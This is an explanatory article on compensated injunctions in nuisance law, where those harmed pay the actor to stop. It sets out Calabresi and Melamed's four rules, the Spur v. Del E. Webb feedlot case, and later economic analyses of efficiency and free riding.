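# Compensated injunctions: when those endangered must pay an actor to stop

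## What is a compensated injunction?

A compensated injunction lets people harmed or endangered by an activity stop it if they pay the losses of whoever carries it on. Ordinarily, a person who wins an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, pays nothing for it, and any money that changes hands goes from the injurer to the injured. Because the injured pay the injurer here, lawyers also call this a purchased injunction or reverse damages. The idea comes from nuisance law, which governs landowners who trouble their neighbours with smoke, noise or smells.

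Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) lists the compensated injunction as the fourth of four ways to settle such a dispute, and many lawyers call it rule four. One of the paper's examples is a factory that burns cheap coal and pollutes a wealthy part of town. Suppose, to use invented figures, that cleaner coal would cost the company an extra $100,000 a year, and that the smoke costs each of 300 households $500 a year, or $150,000 in all. The company is the actor, the party whose activity does the harm, and the householders are those endangered.

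They cannot both have their way, so the law has to favour one of them. The side it favours holds what Calabresi and Melamed call an entitlement, the legal right to prevail in the conflict. A court also takes a side when it turns the householders away, because the company is then free to burn what it likes, and the police will protect the chimney if the householders try to pull it down.

### Four rules for one factory

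A legal system must also decide how to protect an entitlement once somebody has it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so no official has to value it. Under a liability rule, somebody else may take or destroy the entitlement without the holder's consent by paying a price set by a court or another public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell the entitlement, even to a willing buyer. All three rules can apply to the same house in different situations. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, a government can take the house at an official valuation, and a sale the owner made while drunk is not binding on him.

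Calabresi and Melamed thought that inalienability might suit some kinds of pollution, for instance where people now alive are troubled that later generations will face damage they cannot reverse. Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, therefore count six possible outcomes of a nuisance case. Two of these are an unsaleable right to clean air and an unsaleable right to pollute. Money can change the result in the other four, which arise because either party can hold the right and the right can be protected in two ways.

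| | Property rule (the holder may refuse any price) | Liability rule (a public body sets the price) |
|---|---|---|
| **Those endangered hold the entitlement** | Rule one: the actor must stop unless they agree to sell | Rule two: the actor may continue if it pays their assessed damages |
| **The actor holds the entitlement** | Rule three: the actor may continue unless it agrees to sell | Rule four: those endangered may stop the actor if they pay its assessed loss |

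Under rule one, the householders get an ordinary injunction. Nobody can force them to give it up, so the company must pay whatever they ask if it wants to keep burning cheap coal. In the example, the company would offer at most $100,000 for permission to do $150,000 of harm, so it changes its coal. In 1948, a Michigan court issued this kind of injunction against a dog-raising business in a residential neighbourhood.

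Rule two leaves the householders with the entitlement but lets the company keep emitting smoke if it pays them damages set by a court. New York's highest court applied this rule to a cement plant in Boomer v. Atlantic Cement (1970). The company in the example would again prefer to spend $100,000 on better coal rather than pay $150,000 a year in damages.

Rule three gives the entitlement to the company, as a New Jersey court did in 1935 when it refused to act against the noise and odours of a sanitarium. The neighbours cannot force a change, but they can pay for one at a price the company sets if they think the clean air is worth it. In the example, any payment between $100,000 and $150,000 would leave both sides better off, but the company doesn't have to accept it.

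Rule four also gives the entitlement to the company, but the householders may override it by paying what the company would lose by changing its coal. A court or another public body assesses that loss, and if they pay it, the company must comply. The householders can pay $100,000 to be rid of $150,000 of harm, or keep their money and put up with the smoke.

### Why bargaining might make the choice of rule unimportant

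The same coal is burned under all four rules, and under rules one and three the parties reach that result by bargaining alone. Coase had already explained why in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Economists usually asked how to restrain A from harming B, but Coase argued that protecting B harms A, so the task is to avoid the more serious harm.

Coase discussed an English case of 1879 about a confectioner in Wigmore Street, London, who had pounded ingredients with heavy mortars for decades. A doctor moved in behind him and, eight years later, built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen wall, where the noise kept him from listening to his patients' chests. The doctor won an injunction. Coase pointed out that the two could still have bargained. If the mortars added more to the confectioner's income than they took from the doctor's, the confectioner could have paid the doctor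 to waive his right. If the confectioner had won in court, the doctor could have paid him to stop, provided the doctor would lose more income from the noise than the confectioner would from stopping. In either case, the mortars would keep running only if they were worth more than the medical work they prevented.

Coase's example of a rancher and a farmer shows the mechanism. The rancher's third steer destroys another $3 of the neighbouring farmer's crops each year. If the rancher is liable for the damage, the steer costs him $3. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give up the steer, and he forgoes that money by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so liability does not affect whether he keeps it.

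This makes who holds the entitlement irrelevant to how people use their land, though not to who ends up richer. Calabresi and Melamed qualify this by pointing out that how much a person will pay for quiet depends partly on his wealth, and that the entitlement is a form of wealth. A society that starts by giving people a right to quiet may therefore end with somewhat less noise than one that starts by giving them a right to make noise. Both results are efficient, in the sense that no further bargain could make everyone better off, but they need not be identical.

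### Why bargains fail

All of this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. Before people can trade, they must find out whom to deal with, tell them they want to deal, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Economists call these expenses transaction costs, and Calabresi and Melamed use the term more broadly for any obstacle to a bargain, including ignorance. The 300 householders, for example, would have to find one another, agree on a figure, hire a lawyer and watch the chimney afterwards.

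Large numbers of people create two further difficulties of the same kind. A holdout is someone whose consent is necessary and who delays it to get a higher price, like the last householder under rule one who knows that 299 others have signed and asks for $20,000. A free rider is someone who benefits from a payment that others make without contributing a share, like the householder under rule three who claims, to avoid paying, that smoke has never bothered him. Calabresi and Melamed imagine 10,000 neighbours instead of 300. If the law entitles the neighbours to clean air, holdouts will probably prevent the factory from buying them all out, even when the right to pollute is worth more than the clean air. If the law entitles the factory to pollute, free riders will probably prevent the neighbours from raising the money to stop it, even when the clean air is worth more. The entitlement then stays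 where the court put it, even if the court chose wrongly.

Having only a few parties does not guarantee a deal either. The law professors Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, note that one polluter and one resident may fail to agree, since neither has anyone else to trade with and each can hold out for a better price. In the factory example, the most the householders could pay is $50,000 more than the least the company could accept, and the two sides can lose that entire gain if they cannot agree on how to divide it.

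When bargaining fails, the standard solution is for officials to set the price. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the problem with a town that wants to turn 1,000 parcels of land into a park. Each parcel is worth $8,000 to its owner, and each of the 100,000 townspeople would value the park at $100, so the land is worth $8 million to the owners and $10 million to the townspeople. The sale may still fail, because owners who guess that the buyers have $2 million to spare will raise their prices to get a share of it, and the total can exceed $10 million. Even if the owners agree to sell for $8 million, some townspeople will claim not to want the park so that others pay for it.

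A government can use eminent domain, its power to take private property, to acquire the owners' land at an officially assessed price. It can charge the townspeople a benefits tax, which people pay when they gain from a public work, such as a new sidewalk outside their homes. Neither price will be exact, since an owner may be sentimentally attached to his plot and some households will care little for the sidewalk. Calabresi and Melamed defend such rough valuations only on the ground that the market sometimes does worse.

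### Why lawyers had missed the fourth rule

In 1971 the legal scholar Frank Michelman surveyed the law of pollution and listed three rules, under which the plaintiff received an injunction, damages or nothing. That list leaves out an injunction that the plaintiff must pay for. To find it, one has to ask separately who holds the entitlement and how the law protects it, and then notice that the actor's entitlement, like the plaintiff's, could be protected only by a right to compensation. Krier and Schwab found no legal scholar in centuries of common-law commentary who had thought of this rule earlier. Calabresi recalled in *The simple virtues of 'The Cathedral'* that the editors of the *Harvard Law Review* nearly rejected the article that proposed it, although they had commissioned it. The Arizona Supreme Court reached much the same rule in the year the article was published, in a dispute over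 a cattle feedlot, apparently without having heard of the article.

Calabresi and Melamed also saw a practical reason why judges had not led scholars to rule four earlier. Under rule two, each victim can go to court alone, prove an injury and collect damages. Under rule four, a court has to raise the money from the people who benefit. If it charges only those who ask for the injunction, the rest benefit without paying. If it lets one householder stop the smoke and bill the other 299, it must decide how much each of them gains and make them pay even if they deny benefiting. Judges seldom order payment for a benefit nobody asked for unless the gain is beyond dispute and the recipient has in some way acknowledged it.

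Calabresi and Melamed describe rule four as "a kind of partial eminent domain coupled with a benefits tax". The public body takes something from the actor at an assessed price, as it would take land for a park, but it takes only the right to carry on the harmful activity and leaves the company its factory. It then recovers the price from the people who benefit from the cleaner air. Setting a compulsory price keeps the actor from holding out for more, while the tax keeps those who benefit from free riding.

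Legislatures and town councils can tax and courts generally cannot, so Calabresi and Melamed expected rule four to come mostly through political bodies. They thought that in one form or another it "may well be the most frequent device employed". They gave examples but no count. A city might use eminent domain to remove a business that no longer fits the zoning plan, or make a developer give up land for a school and compensate him by letting him build more densely on the rest. A legislature might take away the entitlement to build a supersonic aircraft and compensate the losers. In 1995 Krier and Schwab, looking mainly at judges, still called the rule rare. Both views can be right if a zoning concession counts as a compensated injunction, which is a generous reading of the term.

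The case for compensated injunctions rests on examples like the coal-burning factory, where the householders are rich and the workers and customers are poor. An injunction or a damages award could close or shrink the factory at the workers' expense. Leaving the company alone would protect their wages, but the smoke might continue because the householders could not organise to pay the company to stop. Rule four, the compensated injunction, stops the smoke and makes the householders, who are best able to pay, cover the cost. Calabresi and Melamed concede that one could invent an equally good example for any of the other rules.

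### Rule four and voluntary payment

Rules three and four are easy to confuse because the victims pay the polluter under both. Under rule three, the company can refuse any offer, however large, and keep polluting, whereas under rule four, a valuer sets the payment if the company refuses. This difference also affects the price. A company that can refuse may press for nearly everything that clean air is worth to its neighbours, close to $150,000 in the example. One that cannot refuse receives its own loss of $100,000, if the valuer gets the figure right.

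A government subsidy, such as a tax credit for firms that install cleaner equipment or a grant for those that close an old plant, can look like rule four because it uses public money to end a harm and nobody has to collect contributions from the neighbours. Calabresi and Melamed class it as a variant of rule three, since the polluter must still agree to sell. The state has removed only the taxpayers' freedom to withhold their share. A private purchase compels nobody, and a subsidy compels only the payers. A compensated injunction compels only the actor when one neighbour obtains it at his own expense, while eminent domain with a benefits tax compels both sides.

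An agreed price is poor evidence of which rule applies. Calabresi and Melamed observe that people settle accident claims largely because a court will set the damages if they do not. A company might likewise appear to sign a buyout freely, but do so because it expects a compulsory one if it refuses. If the law would have let the company keep burning coal after refusing the money, the buyout is a rule three purchase. If a public body could then have stopped it by paying an assessed price, the company was bargaining under rule four.

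## What did the court decide in Spur v. Del E. Webb, and did others follow?

The Arizona case concerned a feedlot, a group of pens for fattening cattle for slaughter, about 15 miles west of Phoenix. Its first owners chose the site in 1956 because it was surrounded by farmland. By 1959 there were about 25 feedlots and dairies within seven miles, according to Collins's *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant For Costs Incurred*, a comment published the year after the decision.

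That year the Del E. Webb Development Company bought 20,000 acres nearby to build Sun City, a town for retired people. It paid $750 an acre, when land on the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000. The success of Youngtown, a smaller retirement community next door, also drew it there. Webb opened Sun City on 1 January 1960, and the first houses stood about two and a half miles north of the cattle.

The feedlot and the town then grew towards each other. Spur Industries bought the feedlot in 1960 and enlarged it from 35 acres to 114. The herd grew from at most 13,000 cattle before the sale to between 20,000 and 30,000 afterwards. A herd of 30,000 produces over a million pounds of wet manure a day. Webb meanwhile built southwards, into the prevailing wind. According to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co* (1972), Webb's property had reached Olive Avenue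 by December 1967, and Spur's pens came within 500 feet of that road. Webb complained that the smell and the flies had made more than 1,300 lots unfit to sell.

Webb first tried to buy Spur out. Meeker (2025) recalls in *Overview* that Spur turned down an offer to buy its land and pay for a move. John Meeker, who ran Webb's retirement towns from 1965, complained in *Interview of John Meeker, President, DEVCO* (Sturgeon, 2024) that Spur "wanted a big premium". These accounts give only Webb's side of the negotiation, though the residents' association also mentioned the failed talks in a December 1967 statement. Krier and Schwab thought this kind of one-to-one bargaining could fail.

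Webb went to court that month for a permanent injunction, and Sun City property owners filed 29 suits for damages. The owners claimed that the odours had cut the value of each property by $1,000 to $8,500. Local newspapers covered the dispute from these first suits to the News-Sun's *Court picks defendants* (1973).

In September 1970 the trial judge, Kenneth Chatwin, declared the feedlot a public nuisance and ordered Spur to close it in three stages by the following August. He let the feed mill on the site stay open and rejected Spur's claim that Webb should cover its losses. A month later Spur announced that it had solved the problem with perforated pipes that released a wintergreen-scented vapour whenever the wind blew towards Sun City. The equipment had cost $4,000 and would cost $12,000 a year to run. The evidence that it worked came from two Spur managers, who had driven into town after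 heavy rain and smelled nothing. Spur also appealed, and in March 1971 the Arizona Supreme Court suspended the closure until it decided the case.

### Why Spur had to close

On 17 March 1972 the court unanimously upheld the injunction in an opinion by Vice Chief Justice James Duke Cameron. The opinion relies on the difference between a private nuisance, which interferes with particular people's use of their land, and a public nuisance, which harms a whole community and may also be a crime. An individual can sue over a public nuisance only by showing an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Webb's lost sales were such an injury, so it could sue, and in its suit it could also raise the residents' injury.

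Under an Arizona health statute, a place in a populous area was a public nuisance if flies capable of carrying disease could breed there. Collins thought this made the injunction practically mandatory. Judges in nuisance cases often compare the harm an injunction would do with the harm it would prevent, but the Arizona court did not. In Boomer, by contrast, the New York court weighed total damage of $185,000 against a cement plant that had cost $45 million and employed 300 people, and it let the plant keep running.

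The feedlot was a public nuisance because it bred flies and because the area was "populous". It could not have been one while its only neighbours were farms, so Webb's houses helped to make a lawful business unlawful.

### Coming to the nuisance

Spur could answer that the cattle were there first. Lawyers use the phrase "coming to the nuisance" for moving next to an existing harmful activity and then complaining about it. A minority of American courts have refused any remedy to a plaintiff who did so, but most treat it as one factor among several. In the English case that Coase discussed, the doctor won although the confectioner was there first.

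The majority objects that a strict rule would let the first person to arrive impose a burden on all the surrounding land without buying it. A pig farmer on an empty plain could prevent anyone from ever living within a mile of him. The land would also lose value, since buyers pay less for a site that smells. Supporters of the strict rule reply that it gives people a reason not to build where they know they will face a nuisance. Reynolds's *Of Time and Feedlots*, a review of Spur's influence twenty years on, found that courts were moving away from the strict rule. The defence had long been unavailable in public nuisance cases, because arriving first gives nobody a right to commit a crime.

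Cameron applied the doctrine to Webb but not to the residents. If Webb had been the only victim, he wrote, the court would have felt justified in denying it relief. But the residents needed protection, so the court required Spur to move.

Collins found this odd because each resident had also moved in beside an existing feedlot. If coming to the nuisance defeats an individual's claim, the residents could have the feedlot closed when treated as the public, yet each could still lose a suit over the fall in the value of his own house.

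### Why Webb had to pay

The court upheld the injunction but required Webb to indemnify, or compensate, Spur for a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or closing. Cameron wrote that Spur had to move "not because of any wrongdoing on the part of Spur" but for the public's sake. Webb had to pay because it had profited from cheap rural land and could foresee that bringing thousands of people there would make trouble for the feedlot. Spur's predecessors had no reason in 1956 to expect a new town beside them.

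The argument from foresight fits the original 35 acres better than the 79 that Spur added after Webb bought its land. Webb's lawyer made this point at trial, and Spur's side replied that the feedlot had grown by about 300 per cent and Sun City by several thousand per cent. The court's order did not distinguish old pens from new ones. Meeker also objected that Youngtown was already there when the feedlot opened. If so, the area was not purely agricultural even in 1956, although a small community is weak evidence that a town of 14,000 would follow.

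Cameron limited the remedy to cases where a developer foreseeably brings people into a previously agricultural or industrial area and their presence makes the injunction necessary. The business must also be lawful and have no other adequate relief. He added that a feedlot on the outskirts of a city would have to bear its own costs if the city spread towards it.

The court sent the case back to the trial judge to set the compensation, but its instructions were ambiguous. One paragraph of the opinion refers to a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or shutting down, and the next refers to the damages Spur sustained as a reasonable and direct result of the injunction. The second measure could be much larger, because a business that moves may lose customers and cattle moved late in fattening lose weight. Spur's lawyer had told the court in 1971 that the company might lose nearly $2 million.

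Meeker puts the cost of Spur's move, which Webb paid, at $1,224,000. He says Webb preferred this to spending an estimated $1.5 million to $2 million on taking the case to the US Supreme Court. He gave the figure from memory, not from a court record, and he could misremember. He told Sturgeon that Spur had fed 50,000 cattle, well above the number the court accepted. Still, he ran the business that paid, and the sum is below the loss Spur's lawyer had predicted, as one would expect if Webb paid only for the move.

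If the figure is right, Webb paid about $940 for each of the 1,300 lots it said it could not sell, slightly less than the smallest loss any resident claimed in the 1967 suits. Webb had saved roughly $25 million by buying farmland at $750 an acre instead of land at the edge of Phoenix at $2,000, so the payment equaled about a twentieth of its savings. According to Meeker, Webb got the arrangement it had originally wanted, except that Spur could no longer refuse it.

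### The residents' claim and Justice Holohan's dissent

The residents' own suit was still pending. Spur had lost its feedlot and now faced damages for the years the feedlot had operated, so it asked the courts to make Webb cover those too. The trial judge dismissed the request. Webb defended the dismissal by arguing that the 1972 decision had already settled everything between the two companies, under the principle that the same matter may not be litigated twice.

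The Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to one in *Spur Feeding Co. v. Superior Court of Maricopa Cty* (1973). Cameron wrote that the first case had raised only two questions, whether Spur must stop and who would pay. The new case had over 400 plaintiffs, and for each one a court would have to decide whether the feedlot had harmed him and whether Webb's conduct towards him obliged it to reimburse Spur. The decision gave Spur the chance to prove that Webb owed it reimbursement, but did not order Webb to pay anything. The News-Sun nevertheless reported that Webb would have to pay part of the damages if the residents won. It also counted about 145 residents in the suit, about a third of the court's number.

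Justice Holohan, who had not taken part in the first decision, attacked both decisions. He argued that Spur was a wrongdoer that had enlarged its nuisance year after year, while Webb had every right to build on its own land. The court had first made Webb pay to remove the nuisance, he said, and now seemed ready to make Webb pay for the damage the nuisance had caused. He warned that if the court kept to these rulings, anyone who sent smoke, fumes or stench over his neighbours might be guaranteed economic protection as soon as one of them sued.

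Holohan's prediction does not account for the majority's limits if it is applied to nuisances in general. A factory that opens beside existing houses gets no compensation under Spur, and neither does a feedlot in the path of an ordinary expanding city. A householder who sues over his neighbour's smoke would not have to pay either, because he is not a developer who brought other people to the nuisance. Holohan also overstated the second ruling, which had left Webb's liability open.

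His point about Spur's own conduct is stronger. None of the majority's conditions concerns how much the business expanded after the developer arrived, so an operator that saw a town approaching could triple its acreage and still have its losses covered. If Spur had also won the second claim, it would not have paid for closing or for the harm it caused while open.

The law of indemnity made a compromise difficult. As Collins explained, indemnity moves the whole loss from one party to another, so a judge cannot use it to divide the loss between a developer that chose a bad site and a feedlot that grew. The News-Sun's editorial writer suggested such a division, with Spur paying only its own percentage. Legal scholars later developed theories of this kind. *The Silent Revolution in West Virginia's Law of Nuisance* (Lewin, 1990) proposed "comparative nuisance", under which a court would divide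 the loss according to each side's responsibility, as an alternative to defences based on who arrived first. Lewin had published an article on compensated injunctions in 1986, so he knew the Arizona remedy well.

### Was this rule four?

Law teachers usually present Spur as the example of rule four, and the plaintiff did have to pay the polluter. Krier and Schwab doubted the label because the Arizona court did not let Webb choose between paying and living with the smell. It closed the feedlot to protect the residents and then made Webb cover the cost.

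The difference is clearer if we treat the residents as a third party. Against Spur, they got what rule one would give them, an end to the smell at no cost. Del Webb's payment to Spur settled a separate dispute between the two companies over who should bear the loss. In the coal example, this would be like ordering the factory to change its fuel and then charging the estate agent who had sold the householders their homes.

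Webb's lack of choice also removed a safeguard. When a plaintiff can give up the injunction rather than pay, its decision to pay is evidence that stopping the activity is worth at least what it costs. In Spur, nobody had to make that judgement after learning the price, because the injunction stood whatever figure the trial judge set. Webb had offered to pay for a move before it sued, so it would probably have accepted a price near $1.2 million. It is less clear whether Webb would have accepted $2 million if the court had adopted the wider measure of damages and reached that figure.

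### Why the remedy stayed rare

Commentators mostly liked the decision. Collins thought the principle could apply well beyond the facts to which Cameron had confined it, and he offered three legal bases for it. The first was unjust enrichment, since Webb would profit from lots that only Spur's departure made saleable. The second was the rule that lets a party who played a passive part in causing harm recover from the more active one. The third, on which he thought the court had relied, was indemnity for carrying out someone else's duty. Each basis would have limited the principle differently. Under unjust enrichment, for example, a developer that had already sold every lot would have gained nothing from the closure and might owe nothing.

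Reynolds went further and preferred Spur to Boomer, because Spur removes the nuisance instead of leaving the neighbours with compensation and the dust. He also thought the payment was easier to calculate, because a court need only find the reasonable cost of moving or closing, whereas under Boomer it must value years of living with dust. The Arizona litigation only partly supports that claim, because the opinion contained two different measures of the payment and the known estimates of Spur's loss differ by more than $700,000.

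Other courts did not take up the remedy. In 1982 the US Supreme Court cited Spur and Boomer as examples of judicial ingenuity, but Reynolds found in 1992 that Spur was still the only case in which an operator closed as a nuisance had won such a payment from the successful plaintiff. The nearest precedent was an 1889 Pennsylvania case in which a city won the removal of a mill dam on condition that it do the work at its own expense. A higher court reversed that judgment on other grounds a year later. Meeker said in 1996 that lawyers who recognised his name all remembered the case from law school and asked why Webb had not appealed.

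Later feedlot disputes ended in the traditional ways, with either an ordinary injunction or no relief for the neighbours. In 1983 a New Mexico appeal court allowed an ordinary injunction against a feedlot because it found the flies and odours oppressive. In Idaho two years later, a feedlot's neighbours lost outright after the state's highest court agreed that the jury could weigh the community's interest in the business. Also in 1985, Arizona's own Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a centre serving free meals in a residential part of Tucson and did not make the neighbours pay for it. That outcome is consistent with Spur, because the neighbours were there before the centre.

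Part of the explanation is that neither side in a nuisance suit has much reason to ask for a compensated injunction. A plaintiff wants the activity stopped without having to pay, and offering to pay concedes that the actor may be entitled to continue. An actor wants to stay open, and asking for the cost of moving admits that it might have to move. Spur asked for compensation only as a fallback, while denying that it had to leave. Judges rarely design a remedy that neither party has requested, particularly one that requires a further hearing to value a whole business.

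A court also needs someone to charge. Calabresi and Melamed had recognised that judges would struggle to collect from everyone who benefits. The Spur court avoided this problem only because Webb, a solvent company, had brought the residents there, stood to profit from the closure and was already before the court. The residents could not have taken Webb's place, since in 1967 their association had raised less than $3,000 towards the cost of 29 lawsuits. Most groups of neighbours have no such company behind them. When a city or a health officer sues instead, public nuisance statutes already allow closure without compensation, so a judge has little reason to make the public pay.

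Courts already had the power to order compensated injunctions. Reynolds points out that judges have long been able to attach reasonable conditions to an injunction, and requiring the plaintiff to pay is one such condition. But offering an injunction on those terms would be useless where closing the business would cost far more than the harm it does. The neighbours in Boomer would not have paid to close a $45 million plant to avoid $185,000 of damage, so in practice the court could only compensate them or leave them with nothing.

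Legislatures then passed statutes covering many of the disputes that most resembled Spur. Under an Indiana statute that Reynolds quotes, a farm or factory that has operated for more than a year cannot become a nuisance because its surroundings have changed, as long as it has not significantly changed its hours or type of operation and would not have been a nuisance when it began. Lawyers call the agricultural versions right-to-farm laws. Arizona also adopted one, with an exception for farming that substantially harms public health or safety.

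A developer cannot get an injunction against a feedlot protected by a law like Indiana's, even by offering to pay for one. Rule three applies instead, so the developer must offer the owner a price he will accept, as Webb tried to do before it sued.

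## When does paying an actor to stop give the efficient result?

Writers on nuisance call a result efficient when the total benefit to everyone affected is as large as possible, however they share it. If H is the harm that those endangered would escape and L is the actor's loss from stopping, then stopping adds H to the total and subtracts L. It is therefore efficient when H is larger than L and inefficient when H is smaller. Closing the feedlot was efficient only if the smell's harm to Sun City was larger than Spur's loss from closing, a comparison the Arizona Supreme Court did not make.

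Under rule four, a court sets a price, and those endangered decide whether to pay it to stop the activity. If they can act together, they will pay whenever H is more than the price. If the court sets the price at exactly L, the activity therefore stops when, and only when, stopping is efficient. The court has to find out L but not H, because those endangered judge H for themselves when they decide whether to pay. Under rule two, the court has to find out H instead. It charges the actor H, and the actor continues only if the activity is worth more to it than that.

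L is often much smaller than the value of the business. Krier and Schwab measure it as the cost of the actor's cheapest way of ending the harm, which may be new equipment, lower output or a move. For the coal-burning factory, L is the $100,000 a year for better coal. If a court charged the householders the value of the whole factory, they would refuse to pay and the smoke would continue.

The test also applies to each step of a reduction. Polinsky (1980), in *Resolving Nuisance Disputes*, imagined a factory next to a house, with these figures:

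| Unit of output | Factory's extra profit | Resident's extra harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | $17,000 | $7,000 |
| Second | $13,000 | $7,000 |
| Third | $9,000 | $7,000 |
| Fourth | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Fifth | $1,000 | $7,000 |

If nobody interferes, the factory makes five units, earning $45,000 and doing $35,000 of harm. The resident would not pay $45,000 to close it. But if he could buy out one unit at a time, he would pay $1,000 to stop the fifth and $5,000 to stop the fourth, but would not pay to stop the third. Profit minus harm would then be $18,000, the highest possible, compared with $10,000 at five units. An order that offered him only complete closure would not produce this gain.

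### Why price the actor's loss and not the harm?

An official price is useful when bargaining is hard and a court is unsure which side can avoid the problem more cheaply. Calabresi and Melamed thought this was normal for pollution. They saw no need for an official price where bargaining is easy. If a court is sure which side can avoid the problem more cheaply, it can give the other side the entitlement and save the expense of a valuation.

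The choice between rules two and four then depends partly on whether the householders' harm or the company's loss is easier to value. Under rule two, somebody must value the smoke's harm to each householder, tell all of them about their rights and get them into court. Under rule four, the court values only the company's loss. The company's fuel bills may show what better coal would cost, but the 300 families have no similar record of their harm from smoke. Calabresi and Melamed added that the harm may be easier to value in other disputes.

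Krier and Schwab found a more general difficulty with official prices, because the circumstances that make bargaining hard usually make valuation hard too. If a factory has 10,000 neighbours, for example, it cannot easily bargain with them all, and a judge cannot easily value their losses. Krier and Schwab saw no reason to prefer damages to an injunction when bargaining and valuation both work badly. Rule four seems to avoid this problem, because extra victims do not make it harder to work out one factory's loss from its accounts.

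### Why rule four brings back the free rider

In Krier and Schwab's main example, a business like Spur's does $100,000 of harm to its neighbours. The business is worth $50,000 to its owner in one case and $500,000 in the other. In both, any way of ending the harm without closing would cost more than the business is worth. The efficient result is to close the business in the first case and keep it open in the second.

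Rule two gives the right result in both cases. The judge sets damages at $100,000. The owner of the $50,000 business closes it, because the damages are twice what the business is worth. The owner of the $500,000 business pays the damages and stays open.

Rule four should give the same results. The judge sets the price of closure at $50,000 or $500,000, and the residents, who suffer $100,000 of harm, decide whether to pay it. They should pay if the price is $50,000 and put up with the smell if it is $500,000.

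But suppose there are 1,000 residents, each suffering $100 of harm. If all of them contribute, closing the $50,000 business costs each one $50, but each is tempted to free ride. If 400 refuse, the other 600 must pay about $83 each, which is still less than the harm they suffer. If 600 refuse, the remaining 400 would owe $125 each, more than the smell costs them, and the purchase fails. The feedlot stays open although closing it would leave the two sides $50,000 better off in total.

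Courts set prices because large groups of people cannot bargain, yet rule four works only if a large group agrees to pay. Krier and Schwab call this the paradox of rule four. It does not arise when there is only one victim, or a few who can act together.

Polinsky thought that many people could usually act as a single party through a class action, in which one lawsuit represents them all. Krier and Schwab doubted that the lawyer would know what clean air was worth to each client, or would put the clients' interests before his own fee. They had the same doubt about Webb representing Sun City's residents. A developer cares mainly about the lots it has not yet sold, so it might refuse a price that existing residents would gladly have had it pay.

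A judge could order the residents to pay, which would end the free riding. But then, as in Spur, nobody would have to weigh the price against the harm, and the closure would be efficient only if the judge had guessed both H and L correctly.

### The double reverse twist

Krier and Schwab's solution starts with what they call the best-chooser principle. Other things being equal, a court that sets a price should give the decision to the party best able to make it. That is usually the side with fewer people, here the business.

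Rule two already lets the business choose, but it makes the business pay damages if it stays open. Krier and Schwab assume, as the Arizona court did about Spur, that the business has done nothing to deserve that. They therefore propose an order they call the double reverse twist:

1. The judge estimates the harm to the residents, just as under rule two. In the example it is $100,000.
2. The judge lets the business stay open and owe nothing.
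3. The judge also orders the residents to pay the business $100,000 if it closes, dividing the bill among them by, for instance, the value of their lots.
4. The business decides.

The owner of the $50,000 business closes it and takes the $100,000, while the owner of the $500,000 business stays open. Both decisions are efficient. The court has already ordered each resident to pay his share, so none can avoid it.

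The next table shows how each rule changes the two sides' wealth, compared with a business that stays open and pays nothing.

| | Business worth $50,000 | Business worth $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule two** | Closes: business loses $50,000, residents gain $100,000 | Stays open: business loses $100,000, residents gain $100,000 |
| **Rule four, if the residents can unite** | Closes: business breaks even, residents gain $50,000 | Stays open: no change |
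| **Rule four, if they cannot** | Stays open: no change | Stays open: no change |
| **Double reverse twist** | Closes: business gains $50,000, residents break even | Stays open: no change |

Closing the small business always creates a $50,000 surplus, but the rules divide it differently. The residents keep all of it under rule four, because they pay only what the business loses, while the business keeps all of it under the double reverse twist, because the residents pay the full value of what they gain. Krier and Schwab answered that rule two can also give the actor the whole surplus. In Boomer the cement company, though the wrongdoer, paid for the damage it did and kept the rest of its plant's value. They also suggested charging someone other than the residents, such as Webb.

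Ayres and Goldbart, in *Optimal Delegation and Decoupling in the Design of Liability Rules*, agreed that judges should mainly ask who chooses better, not who holds the entitlement at the start. They also showed that many payment schemes can lead to the same decision but divide the money differently. In the feedlot example, the owner will decide correctly as long as the payments leave him $100,000 better off if he closes than if he stays open. A court could charge him $50,000 if he stays open and pay him $50,000 if he closes. The small business would still close, and the residents would keep the $50,000 surplus. The large one would stay open and pay $50,000 for the harm it does. If the court insists that a blameless owner must never pay, it has to offer the whole $100,000 for closure, and the surplus goes to him.

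In *Unifying remedies*, Levmore called such rules startling because they break the convention that people who have been wronged do not have to pay. He thought breaking it could encourage honest claims. Residents who expect damages have a reason to exaggerate the harm, but they lose that reason if the court might use the same figure to calculate what they owe. If they were certain they would have to pay, they would have a reason to understate the harm.

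The double reverse twist depends on the court's estimate of harm. Rule four was attractive because a court could look at one company's accounts and leave the residents to judge their own losses. But the twist gives the decision to the business, so the court must estimate the harm the smell does to every resident. Krier and Schwab admit that if the best chooser is also the party whose costs are easiest to assess, no rule with an official price can use both advantages. A single polluter with many neighbours will often be in that position.

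The twist is also not strictly a compensated injunction, because the business can refuse the $100,000 and carry on. The arrangement resembles a subsidy for closing, funded by a compulsory charge on the neighbours.

### What happens when the price is wrong

Polinsky's main objection to official prices was that courts make mistakes. Krier and Schwab illustrate this with a polluter who could stop for $100,000 and does $120,000 of harm. If the judge underestimates the harm and sets damages at $90,000, the polluter pays and keeps polluting, at a net loss to society of $20,000.

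The same thing can happen under rule four. Suppose again that L is $100,000 and H is $120,000, but the court prices the actor's loss at $130,000. The residents decline to pay, and society loses the same $20,000. Now suppose that H is only $80,000 and the court sets the price at $70,000. The residents pay and close a business worth more than the harm it did, which again wastes $20,000. An error changes the decision only if H lies between the actor's true loss and the court's figure. If the harm were $200,000, the residents would pay at either price, and the mistake would change only how much they paid the actor.

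Two parties might correct an error in the official price by bargaining. If the official price is $130,000, the residents can offer $110,000, which the actor should accept because its loss is only $100,000. If the official price is $70,000 and the harm is $80,000, the residents would gain $10,000 by paying the actor to stop, but the actor would lose $30,000. It could instead pay them $20,000 to let it continue. Both deals become unlikely when there are 1,000 residents.

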